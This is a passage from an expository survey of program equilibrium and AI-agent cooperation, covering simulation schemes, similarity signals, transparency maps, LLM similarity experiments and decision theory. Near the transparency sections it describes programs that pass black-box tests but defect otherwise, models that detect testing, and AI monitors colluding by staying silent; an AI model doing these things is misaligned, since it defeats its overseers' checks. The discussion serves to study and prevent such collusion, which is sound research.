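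Player 1 therefore has to know whom to fine. If it simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have defected first, or it may have been punishing player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation. Fining the wrong player would reward the one who broke the agreement. Cooper and colleagues prove that no choice of whom to simulate, and how often, solves this problem for Oesterheld's original programs.

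### Simulating with shared random numbers

Their solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, which determines when the simulations stop. Each program does the following:

1. It counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, it plays an opening move.
3. Otherwise, it runs every player's program, including its own, on the same sequence with the first number removed, then with the first two removed, and so on up to T.
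4. It treats the results as the moves of T earlier rounds, and chooses its own move by a rule that can use this whole history.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the sequence starts 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Three numbers come before 0.02, so T is 3. When the first three numbers are removed, the sequence starts with 0.02 and every program plays its opening move, which is round 1. Removing two numbers gives round 2, removing one gives round 3, and the real move is round 4. The simulations all stop at the same number, so they can't go on forever. A simulated program's input doesn't show how many numbers were removed from the front, so the program can't compute whether its move is the real one.

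The programs also need to store their results. This example has only nine different simulations, one for each of three programs in each of three earlier rounds, but a program that recomputed each result every time it was needed would run 63. Without storage, the average running time is infinite when ε is small, even though the programs halt with probability 1. Storing results makes it finite as long as the rules themselves are quick to compute.

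Player 1 can now fine whoever defected first, and players 2 and 3 can defect after any defection. If player 2 defects from the start, it gets 11 with probability ε, when the real move is the opening one. Otherwise, both punishments apply and it gets 5. Its average payoff is 5 + 6ε, or 5.3 at ε = 0.05, compared with 6 for cooperating. The agreement holds if ε is at most 1/6.

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs, with any number of players. For any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minimax payoff, there is an equilibrium that produces them if ε is small enough. This includes payoffs that require a shared lottery.

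The theorem requires more coordination than Oesterheld's original program did. All players must use the same random sequence and the same ε. If their values of ε differ, the programs still halt, but the theorem no longer applies. The players must also avoid private random numbers, which would make their moves unpredictable. If a simulated program uses private random numbers, the others learn only that it did, and they can punish it for doing so.

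### What private randomness costs

Without a shared random sequence, each program can use its own random numbers and pass those to its simulations. The programs still halt, but they no longer simulate the same history. One program may simulate a defection and start punishing, while another simulates everyone cooperating and keeps cooperating.

This does not matter in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, because the punishments add up even when they do not happen together. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these games. The three-player example above is one of them, so the players can still sustain full cooperation.

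In other games, a player can profit by breaking the agreement only some of the time. Suppose player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double and either returns $4 or keeps all $6. They agree that player 1 will send the money and player 2 will return $4, which leaves player 2 with $2. If player 2 is greedy with probability q, player 1 sees greed in the simulation, and so keeps the $3, with about the same probability, but independently of what player 2 actually does. Player 2 then averages (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars. At q = 1/4 this is $2.25, more than the $2 player 2 gets by always keeping the agreement.

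Player 1 can prevent this by simulating player 2 twice, with fresh random numbers each time, and sending the money only if both simulations return $4. The factor 1 − q becomes (1 − q)², and no value of q gives player 2 more than $2. These simulations are safe to run because player 2's program can return the money without simulating anyone.

More simulations do not always help. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can take 14, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. With shared randomness, the threat of lawyers sustains cooperation because the other two pirates see the same defection and act together.

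Suppose randomness is private, pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, and each of the other two independently detects this and hires a lawyer with probability 3/4. When pirate 1 defects, both lawyers appear only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 averages 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely only on simulation cannot sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness. Tennenholtz's programs can, because they compare program texts. It is still unknown which payoffs simulation can support in general.

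### Watching a simulation together

Another way to ensure that the players see the same history is to show them the same simulation. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer imagine a device that holds both agents' code, simulates their meeting and shows them the result before they act. Only their moves in the real game affect payoffs.

One simulation is not enough for cooperation, because agents who have watched it know that they are in the real encounter, where nobody will see their moves before responding, so they both defect. The simulated agents must therefore have a device of their own, as must the agents it simulates, and so on. Each device has a small chance, such as 1 percent, of failing to run, which keeps the simulations from continuing forever.

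An agent about to move may have watched any number of nested simulations, but it cannot tell how many more are above it. If each simulation device runs with probability p, the chance that the agent is in the real encounter is 1 − p. If both agents cooperate until they see a defection and then defect, an agent that defects first gains 1 in the real encounter but loses 1 in a simulation, because its defection makes the real agents defect. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile when p is at least one half. At p = 0.99, defecting first would have a 99 percent chance of losing 1 and a 1 percent chance of gaining 1.

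The paper proves that this set-up is equivalent to a repeated game, with any number of players. The usual folk theorem therefore applies, and some of the equilibria are unfair. For example, one agent could demand that it defects and the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovařík and his co-authors expect joint simulation to help in practice, because every player would have to agree to use the device and would agree only if it expected to gain.

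A known limit on the number of simulations prevents cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If the device never runs more than three levels deep, an agent that has seen three levels knows it is in the real encounter and defects. Agents at every other level then defect too, as in a repeated game with a known last round. Cooperation by simulation also assumes that the agents cannot tell a simulation from reality, which gets harder to ensure as they interact more with the outside world.

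### Paying to simulate

Sometimes only one side can simulate the other, and it must pay to do so. In the main example of *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI from the company Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000, including Alice's savings. Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to defect, so she declines.

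Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out what it will do. She would rather not pay if she could trust Bobble, and Bobble would like to defect if she does not check. In the new equilibrium, each side randomises so that the other has no reason to change:

- Bobble defects with probability 7/100. Trusting blindly then costs Alice an average of $7,000 in stolen savings, the same as the price of a simulation.
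- Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Defecting then earns Bobble an average of $25,000, the same as cooperating.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If simulation becomes cheaper, Bobble defects less often, but Alice still simulates with probability 5/6, because that probability depends only on Bobble's payoffs. If simulation costs more than $20,000, Alice cannot gain from this arrangement. Even when simulation is cheap, there is another equilibrium in which Alice expects Bobble to defect and walks away without simulating.

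The paper proves a general result for games in which the only obstacle is that one player cannot trust the other, and both would be better off if the untrusted player could commit openly to a move. If simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, and barring certain ties in the payoffs, the game with simulation has an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game.

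This result assumes that Alice learns the AI's actual move, even if the AI chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* considers what happens if she learns only the probabilities. Bobble could then have its AI defect just under 20 percent of the time. On average, Alice would still do slightly better by trusting it than by walking away, but the gain would be too small to pay for the simulation.

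In other games, simulation helps one player at the other's expense. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. But a player can also be worse off for being able to simulate, even for free:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Column always does better with Left, so Row plays Down and gets 2. If Column expects Row to simulate, it can play Right, knowing that Row will see this and respond with Up. Column then gets 2 instead of 1, and Row gets 1 instead of 2.

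Simulation can hurt both players when cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose two partners can start a business that earns each of them 100, and the first partner protects their share with a four-letter password. The second could try to guess it, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess leads to jail. Without simulation, they start the business and nobody tries to steal. If the second partner can easily simulate the first choosing a password, the second will learn the password and steal the money. The first foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

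## Cooperation with partial knowledge of the other agent

Agents that compare program texts, search for proofs or run simulations all need access to the other agent's program. Many companies that run AI agents will not share a model's internal files, but they may disclose its base model or let outsiders question it. Cooperation can rest on much less information than the full program, provided that the information changes when the other agent's behaviour does.

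### A single number for the difference between two policies

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each agent learns only one number about the other. Each player submits a *policy*, a rule that picks a move, or a lottery between moves, for every possible value of that number. The number measures how differently the two policies make this decision, and each policy receives it before moving, though it may contain random noise. A mediator could supply the number, or the agents might see for themselves that the same code produced them both.

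If Row's policy p receives the reading d₁ and Column's policy q receives d₂, they play p(d₁) and q(d₂). Row's payoff is the base game's payoff for those moves, averaged over the noise. Equilibrium is defined as in a program game. Switching policies also changes the readings, which can deter defection.

A *threshold policy* cooperates if its reading is at most a threshold θ and defects otherwise. The difference between two such policies is the gap between their thresholds. Suppose each policy's reading is this gap plus separate random noise, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, so no reading exceeds 1 and both always cooperate.

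Now suppose Row lowers its threshold by x, where x is at most one half. Column reads x plus noise and cooperates if the total is at most 1, which has probability 1 − x. Row reads the same gap but has a threshold of only 1 − x, so it cooperates with probability 1 − 2x. In this dilemma, a player's expected payoff is 1, minus its own probability of cooperating, plus twice the other's. Row therefore gets

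1 − (1 − 2x) + 2(1 − x) = 2,

exactly what it had before. Larger cuts make Row worse off, and so does raising the threshold. The last column of the table shows Row's payoff if cooperation were worth 3 to the other player instead of 2.

| Row's threshold | Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Row's payoff | Row's payoff if cooperation gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 100% | 75% | 1.5 | 2.25 |
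| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 25% | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

With the usual payoffs, cooperation is only just stable, because Row neither gains nor loses by lowering its threshold to 0.5. If cooperation gives the other player more than 2, Row loses by choosing any threshold other than 1.

The game has many other equilibria. Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is stable. For example, two players who both choose 0.5 cooperate half the time and get 1.5 each. Two policies with thresholds at or below 0 always defect, which is also stable.

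### What noise does to the threshold

In this model, cooperation depends on the shape of the noise, not the amount. If the noise ranged from 0 to 100, thresholds of 100 would work just as well. If the noise has no upper limit, only a policy that cooperates at every reading can be sure of cooperating with its copy, and the other player can exploit such a policy freely. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* shows that with bell-shaped noise and the payoffs of the running example, both players must choose the same threshold, no higher than the most common value of the noise. Each then cooperates at most half the time and gets a payoff of at most 1.5.

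Even with perfect readings, players who choose generous thresholds can be exploited. If both thresholds are 1, Row can lower its threshold to 0.4. The gap of 0.6 is above Row's threshold but below Column's, so Row defects, Column cooperates and Row gets 3. To prevent this, both players need a threshold of 0, so that any difference triggers defection.

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider players who can sometimes falsify the signal so that it reads zero whatever they submit. If this works with probability f, the other player still cooperates with probability f against a player who always defects, and the defector gets 1 + 2f on average. Full cooperation gives each player 2, so it is stable only if f is at most one half.

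### Which agreements a similarity signal can support

In principle, one number can support as much cooperation as full access to code. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem: for any strategies that give both players at least their minimax payoffs, some measure of difference makes those strategies an equilibrium. The measure can simply be 0 if both players submit the agreed policies and 1 otherwise, with each policy punishing the other player when it is 1. But whoever computes this measure must then make the comparison that CliqueBot makes itself, and the measure has little to do with similarity in the ordinary sense.

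More natural measures of similarity allow fewer agreements. Suppose the measure treats the players alike, no policy looks more similar to a given policy than its own copy, and a player can make any move while looking as different as possible from the other player. Suppose also that the game is symmetric and each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from the two moves, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Then an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff unless another equilibrium is better for both. Roughly, if one player were getting less, it could do better by copying the other's policy. This rules out unequal agreements, such as payoffs of 2.4 and 1.2, which programs that compare texts can sustain.

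The result fails if players who cooperate still have conflicting interests. For example, two players who cooperate may then have to decide who gets the larger share of a bonus. A similarity signal can get them to cooperate but doesn't determine how they split the bonus.

### Training networks to use the signal

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could learn such policies in a more complicated dilemma. Each move was a function with ten inputs and three outputs. A player cooperated more the closer its function was to a fixed "cooperate" function, and defected more the closer it was to a fixed "defect" function. Each player received −1 for full mutual cooperation and −5 for full mutual defection. Each network received a noisy reading of the average distance between its outputs and the other network's.

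The networks took turns training, each learning to do as well as possible against the current version of the other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. A network gains by cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent already rewards similarity, and since two random networks don't, neither gains by starting.

In another 28 runs, each network first practised against copies of itself and against random networks. All 28 runs produced networks that cooperated at low readings and moved towards defection at higher ones. After the networks trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs still cooperated partially. The average payoff across all runs was −2.77, slightly closer to the payoff for full cooperation than to the payoff for full defection. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average.

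The practice stage gave the networks the basic shape of the policy they needed, so the experiment shows that cooperation can survive further selfish training but doesn't show that selfish training alone produces it. The pairs cooperated almost fully at the start of the second stage, but quickly became less cooperative. Telling copies from random networks is also easier than telling a cooperative opponent from a trained defector.

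### Transparency maps

A similarity reading is only one form of partial knowledge. Duclaux and colleagues describe others with a *transparency map*, a rule that determines what one program learns about the other. The players choose their programs from a fixed, finite set. For each program Row might choose, the map gives Column's program a belief, meaning a probability for every program in the set. Column's program chooses its move based on this belief, without seeing Row's code. A second map does the same for Row's program.

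If each player's belief always gives the opponent's true program a probability of 1, the game is the ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, players learn nothing about each other's programs, so choosing a program amounts to choosing a move. In an intermediate case, a player might learn only which company made the opponent's program, and spread the probability over all the programs that company makes.

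Partial knowledge can support cooperation only if it reveals something about behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program it might submit, every belief it might receive and every move it might want to make, there is another program that

- gives the opponent exactly the same belief as the original, and
- makes the desired move on the belief it receives.

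They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has exactly the same pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes as the base game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

Suppose two programs form an equilibrium in which Column cooperates. Row can switch to a program that looks the same to Column but defects. Column's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and Row gets 3. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. By the same argument, in an equilibrium of any game each player's move must be a best response to the other's, because otherwise the player could switch to a better move unnoticed. Conversely, the base game's equilibria remain equilibria, as they do in the ordinary program game.

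If Column learns only the name of the company that made Row's program, and that company makes both a program that cooperates with Column and one that defects against it, Row can submit the defector at no risk. The similarity reading in the threshold game avoids this problem because Row cannot defect more often against Column without widening the gap that Column observes. Comparing only the sizes of the two networks would not avoid it, because Row could retrain its network to defect without changing its size.

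Duclaux and colleagues apply the argument to *black-box testing*, in which a tester sees how a program responds to chosen inputs but not how it works. Suppose Column tests Row's program on a thousand inputs and cooperates only if it behaves well on all of them. Row can submit a program that responds correctly to those inputs and defects on any other. If the real encounter looks different from the tests, Column cannot use the results to predict what Row's program will do. As with simulation, tests can deter defection only if a program cannot distinguish them from the real encounter. Researchers who evaluate AI systems worry about models that detect when someone is testing them.

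The theorem gives a sufficient condition for cooperation to fail, but it does not establish how much information is enough for cooperation. More information might even disrupt an agreement, because it changes the programs' inputs and therefore their responses. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether greater transparency always preserves the outcomes that less transparency can sustain.

### How cooperation rises with transparency

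To see what happens between the extremes, they returned to the eight programs they had studied under full transparency, with the same payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Each program applied its usual rule to every opponent it considered possible and added up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperated if the total reached a threshold α, called the *caution parameter*. With α = 0.8, for example, DUPOC cooperates if it assigns at least 80 percent probability to programs that it can prove would cooperate. It can therefore be exploited, because the real opponent may be one of the others.

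The beliefs favoured programs close to the real one, with closeness measured in two ways. The behavioural signal used the number of the eight opponents that two programs treated differently, and the syntactic signal used the number of edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's. The transparency level is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so at a level of 0.5 the signal supplies 1.5 bits.

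The table shows the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation became an equilibrium, searching in steps of 0.01.

| Caution α | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs needed more information. At α = 1, only full transparency was enough, because every weaker signal left some probability on DefectBot and the other programs. For the less cautious programs, code structure was enough at lower levels than behaviour was, while the reverse held for the more cautious ones.

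Cooperation appeared abruptly as the level rose. With a caution of 0.8 and a behavioural signal, every equilibrium at a level of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it when more successful programs spread. The same happened at every higher level, even though mutual defection remained an equilibrium.

With behavioural signals, there were exceptions below the threshold, where populations never settled at a few low transparency levels, such as 0.13 to 0.15 for a caution of 0.8 and 0.34 to 0.37 for 0.9. They cycled among CUPOD, DUPOC, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both players cooperated in about 20 percent of encounters over the long run. The single threshold also depends on the assumption that programs cannot prove within their budgets that another program's search has failed. If they can, full cooperation still appears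 at high transparency, but more cautious programs can also sustain it in separate ranges at low transparency.

Duclaux and colleagues mainly want to prevent this kind of cooperation. Some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another and report problems. If each system has a reason to report the other but both stay silent, they are cooperating against their overseers' interests. The experiments suggest that limiting what such systems can learn about one another could make collusion harder. The exact thresholds apply only to these eight small programs and the beliefs the experimenters gave them.

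### Telling language models how similar their partner is

Language model agents often have something in common with their partners, since many run on the same few models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models respond to a similarity score in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the running example. They told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They also told it that both agents could see the score and that each was trying to maximise its own points. They collected ten responses at each level.

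| Model | Cooperation as the score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | switches abruptly from none to full |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | rises to full over several levels |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | rises from none to full |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | peaks at 70% for a score of 80%, then falls to none |
| GPT-5.4 mini | never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | mixes both moves at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rises |

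The six models in the first three rows all reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected.

Many of the models explained their choice with a simple calculation, which assumes that the partner makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2s on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when s is above one half. Gemini 3 Flash followed this rule almost exactly when it had more time to reason. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 or 10 lowered the threshold to 20 or 10 percent, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then began to cooperate almost fully at scores between 10 and 30 percent.

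This calculation treats a model's own choice as evidence about its partner's, which is controversial. GPT-5.4 mini rejected it even at 100 percent, reasoning that defection is better against either move and that a partner who reasons the same way will also defect. When Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the explanations, concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. The models that cooperated appeared to do so because they expected to earn more themselves.

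Results were weaker in other games. In a three-player game where each player could contribute to a shared pool, only one of the five models tested, Gemini, cooperated often at scores of 60 percent and above. If each partner has a 50 percent chance of matching a player's contribution, the chance that both contribute is only 25 percent. In the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together but a hunter who pursues it alone gets nothing, models usually cooperated without a score and cooperated less when given a low one.

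### Whether similar models should trust the score

The models' responses to the score did not depend much on whether it was reliable. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. Rewording the score as a percentage of difference made Claude defect at every level and made Gemma cooperate only when the difference was zero. When Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded it, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent.

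The experimenters then measured how similar five of the models were, using questions from four existing tests, and gave the models those scores. High agreement on personality and moral questions produced average payoffs of 1.71 and 1.73. The models agreed much less on a set of very hard academic questions, and scores from that test led to an average of 1.02, close to the payoff for mutual defection. But when the models judged similarity themselves, after reading each other's answers and explanations to the same hard questions, they rated their partners as far more similar than the answers were, and the average rose to 1.62.

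Such scores can mislead a cooperative model. Apart from the direct comparison on the hard academic questions, every measured score was between 62 and 99 percent, including those for GPT-5.4 mini, which defected whatever the score. A model that cooperates because it agrees with GPT-5.4 mini on questions about personality or morals gets 0. The signal that Oesterheld and colleagues studied is more useful because it compares how the two policies make the decision at hand.

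There is also evidence that similarity between models affects how they treat each other. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* examined 276 pairs of language models in eight games and found that pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more but produced less novel work. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) found that, in repeated games with a shared pool, models told they were playing against copies of themselves contributed different amounts than models told only that they were playing against another AI agent.

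Training models alike makes it easier to predict one model's choice from another's, but it does not determine whether they cooperate or defect. Two copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro that know they are identical both cooperate and get 2 each, while two copies of GPT-5.4 mini with the same knowledge both defect and get 1 each.

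## Agents that predict each other and themselves

The copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini in effect disagreed about whether an agent's own choice is evidence about its partner's. Philosophers and game theorists have debated this question for decades. The question matters most when agents cannot read each other's code, because each must predict the other from whatever else it knows, including what it knows about itself.

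### The argument from symmetry

In 1966 the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that rational players should cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter developed the idea in *Scientific American* in 1983 and called such players *superrational*. The argument has six steps:

1. Both players are fully rational, and both know it.
2. The payoff table is symmetric, and the players have the same information.
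3. A problem has only one rational answer, so two rational players with the same problem reach the same answer.
4. The players will therefore either both cooperate or both defect.
5. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.
6. The rational choice is therefore to cooperate.

A conventional game theorist can accept the first five steps and still defect, because those steps also hold if defection is the rational answer and both players defect. Step 6 treats each player as choosing between the two matching outcomes, but a player controls only one of the two moves. Row's choice does not cause Column's, so Row cannot bring about mutual cooperation by cooperating.

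Step 3 is also open to doubt, since rational players may have several acceptable answers or may randomise. Randomising does not change the conclusion here, because if both players cooperate with the same probability x, each gets an average payoff of 1 + x, which is highest when x is 1. It matters more in the game of fighting and relinquishing that Kalai and colleagues describe. Symmetry gives superrational players no way to decide who fights, so they would randomise independently and do worse than they would with a shared coin toss.

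Hofstadter tried his argument on 20 friends, each of whom chose one move to play against all the others. Mutual cooperation paid $3 each, mutual defection paid $1 each, and a player who defected against a cooperator got $5. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. The friends were intelligent and faced the same problem, but this was evidently not enough to make them choose alike.

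### Causal and evidential reasoning

An exact copy of an agent is much more likely to make the same choice as the agent. In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent plays a single round against a copy of itself and has conclusive proof that the copy runs the same decision algorithm. The philosopher David Lewis discussed the case in 1979, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses it to introduce a theory of agents that predict themselves.

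There are two main theories of how the agent should choose. On both, it should pick the move with the higher expected payoff, but they use different probabilities:

- In *causal decision theory*, the agent considers only what its move would bring about. Its move has no effect on the twin's, so the probability that the twin cooperates is the same for both moves, and the agent defects, as in the ordinary dilemma.
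- In *evidential decision theory*, the agent uses the probability that the twin cooperates given the move that the agent itself makes. It chooses the move that it would be most pleased to learn it had made.

Suppose the twin matches the agent's move with probability q, whichever move that is. The evidential calculation gives:

- for cooperating, 2q + 0(1 − q) = 2q;
- for defecting, 1q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q.

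Cooperating is better news when 4q is greater than 3, so q must exceed 3/4.

| Probability of a match | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

The language models that Kundu and colleagues tested often used a lower threshold of one half, because they assumed that a partner who did not match would defect. In both calculations, an agent gains from cooperating when doing so raises the probability that its partner cooperates by more than one half, because cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and the partner's cooperation raises it by 2.

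Two unrelated players who each cooperate 90 percent of the time make the same move in 82 percent of rounds, but neither player's move is evidence about the other's. An evidential reasoner who knew this would defect despite the frequent agreement, because its partner would cooperate 90 percent of the time either way.

### The causal theorist's reply

A causal theorist can accept that the twins will make the same move and still recommend defection. The agent cannot change what its twin does, and defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whichever move the twin makes. On this view, an agent that cooperates because cooperating is evidence of a good outcome is making a mistake, since its choice does not cause the twin to cooperate.

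In a standard medical example of this mistake, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Giving up smoking might be evidence that a person lacks the gene, but it would not change their genes, so someone who enjoys smoking has no reason to stop. Defenders of evidential reasoning often reply that a person who has noticed the craving already has evidence of the gene and learns nothing more by smoking. This reply is harder to apply to the twin case, because the twins share the reasoning that determines their choice, and an agent does not know what its reasoning will conclude until it has finished.

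Evidential reasoners also point out that two of them get 2 each in the twin dilemma, while two causal reasoners get 1 each. Lewis's general answer to such arguments is that some situations reward irrational people. Each cooperating twin could have got 3 by defecting, since the other cooperated. The causal reasoners did worse only because their partners defected, which neither could control.

Causal and evidential decision theory agree when a developer chooses the code before making the copies. That choice causes both moves, so both theories favour code that cooperates with its twin. They disagree about an agent that already exists and is choosing its own move. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential reasoning, has constructed cases in which a causal reasoner makes a plan and then departs from it. Another alternative is functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were fixing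 the output of every copy of its decision procedure. Meulemans and colleagues leave this theory aside because it is hard to formalise for a long series of decisions.

### The grain of truth

Agents seldom have proof that their partner is a copy, so they have to learn how it behaves. A *Bayesian* agent starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and adjusts these probabilities as it observes its partner's behavior. This works only if the right hypothesis is in the set. If Row's only hypotheses are that Column always cooperates and that Column always defects, but Column alternates, Row will have ruled out both hypotheses after two rounds.

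An agent's beliefs have a *grain of truth* if they give some probability, however small, to how the other agents really behave. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied repeated games in which all players know their own payoffs, see every move, and play a best response to beliefs that have a grain of truth. They showed that the players' predictions of future play become accurate and that their behaviour comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

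Accurate prediction does not guarantee cooperation. A repeated prisoner's dilemma has equilibria in which players cooperate for fear of punishment and others in which they always defect, and the theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players reach.

The condition is also hard to meet. Suppose each agent considers every program that takes at most one second per move. To choose its own move, an agent must weigh up all those programs, which takes far longer than a second, so its own program is outside the set that the other agent considers. Adding that program to the set changes the other agent's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may then be missing from the first agent's set. Adding that response to the first agent's set can cause the same problem again.

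John Nachbar, an economist, proved in 1997 and 2005 that such problems are widespread. For a large class of repeated games, no beliefs meet three conditions together:

- each player can learn to predict any strategy in the set it considers;
- the two players' sets are varied in similar ways;
- each player has a best response that is in the set the other considers.

The difficulty remains even with unlimited computing power. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones. But no program can compute AIXI's own choices, so AIXI does not consider environments that contain another AIXI.

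### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein and colleagues found a way around this in 2015. In computability theory, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Usually it answers questions only about programs that cannot consult it, so questions about programs that can consult it require a stronger oracle, and so on. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that can consult it.

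A program could use such a device to predict its own output and then do the opposite, which seems to create a paradox. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this by limiting the questions and allowing some random answers. Each question has the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

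The contrary program can now query the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

The same device works when Row wants to match Column and Column wants to do the opposite of Row. Each can ask the oracle whether the other cooperates with probability greater than one half. If the oracle answers both questions at random, each player cooperates half the time, and every answer is consistent with what the players do. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that there is an oracle that answers all such questions consistently at once.

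In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses of agents whose beliefs cover the whole set. Each agent can therefore reason about others as powerful as itself, and its beliefs have a grain of truth. They also showed that a program can approximate a suitable oracle by making guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. But there may be no way to tell when a guess has stopped changing, so the result proves that the beliefs are coherent without giving a practical way to form them.

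### Predicting one's own actions

The agents in these constructions keep their beliefs about themselves separate from their beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues call such agents *decoupled*. The *embedded* agents that Meulemans and colleagues propose have hypotheses about whole universes. Each hypothesis describes how the agent and everything around it behave, including the other agents.

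A decoupled agent revises its beliefs about the world only when it observes something, while an embedded agent also revises them when it acts, because its action rules out any universe in which it would have acted otherwise. If it cooperates, universes in which both it and its partner cooperate become more likely. To choose a move, it works out what it would believe after making each possible move and picks the one with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs.

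One agent's move need not influence the other's. In every universe the agent considers, its partner chooses independently of the agent's current move, given the moves both have seen so far. The two moves are linked only in the agent's beliefs, because it does not know which universe it is in. A causal reasoner with the same hypotheses would update on what it observes but not on its own choice.

Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential rule partly because it opens new routes to cooperation, but this gives little independent support to the claim that the rule is rational. Their other reason is that it fits existing AI systems better. Language models and other foundation models learn to predict what comes next from everything that came before, including their own earlier outputs. They estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily separate what an action causes from what it indicates.

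An agent can also improve its predictions by treating itself as evidence. Averaged over universes using the agent's own initial probabilities, its predictions are at least as good as they would be if it kept its beliefs about itself and its partner separate. This holds only on average, so an agent that expects its partner to be similar may learn more slowly in a universe where the partner is different.

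### Why simple hypotheses favour similar partners

An agent that prefers simple hypotheses will expect some similarity between itself and other agents from the start. A description of a universe with two unrelated agents must include both programs, while a description of one with two identical agents needs only one program and an instruction to use it twice, which is about half the length. Under the prior that Meulemans and colleagues take from AIXI, every extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's probability. A universe with two copies of an agent is therefore far more probable than one with two particular different agents of the same complexity.

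They prove that under such a prior an agent's own behaviour always carries some information about its surroundings. The amount may be small, because although each possible stranger is less probable than a copy, there are many possible strangers and their probabilities add up. Their total probability also depends on the language the programs are written in.

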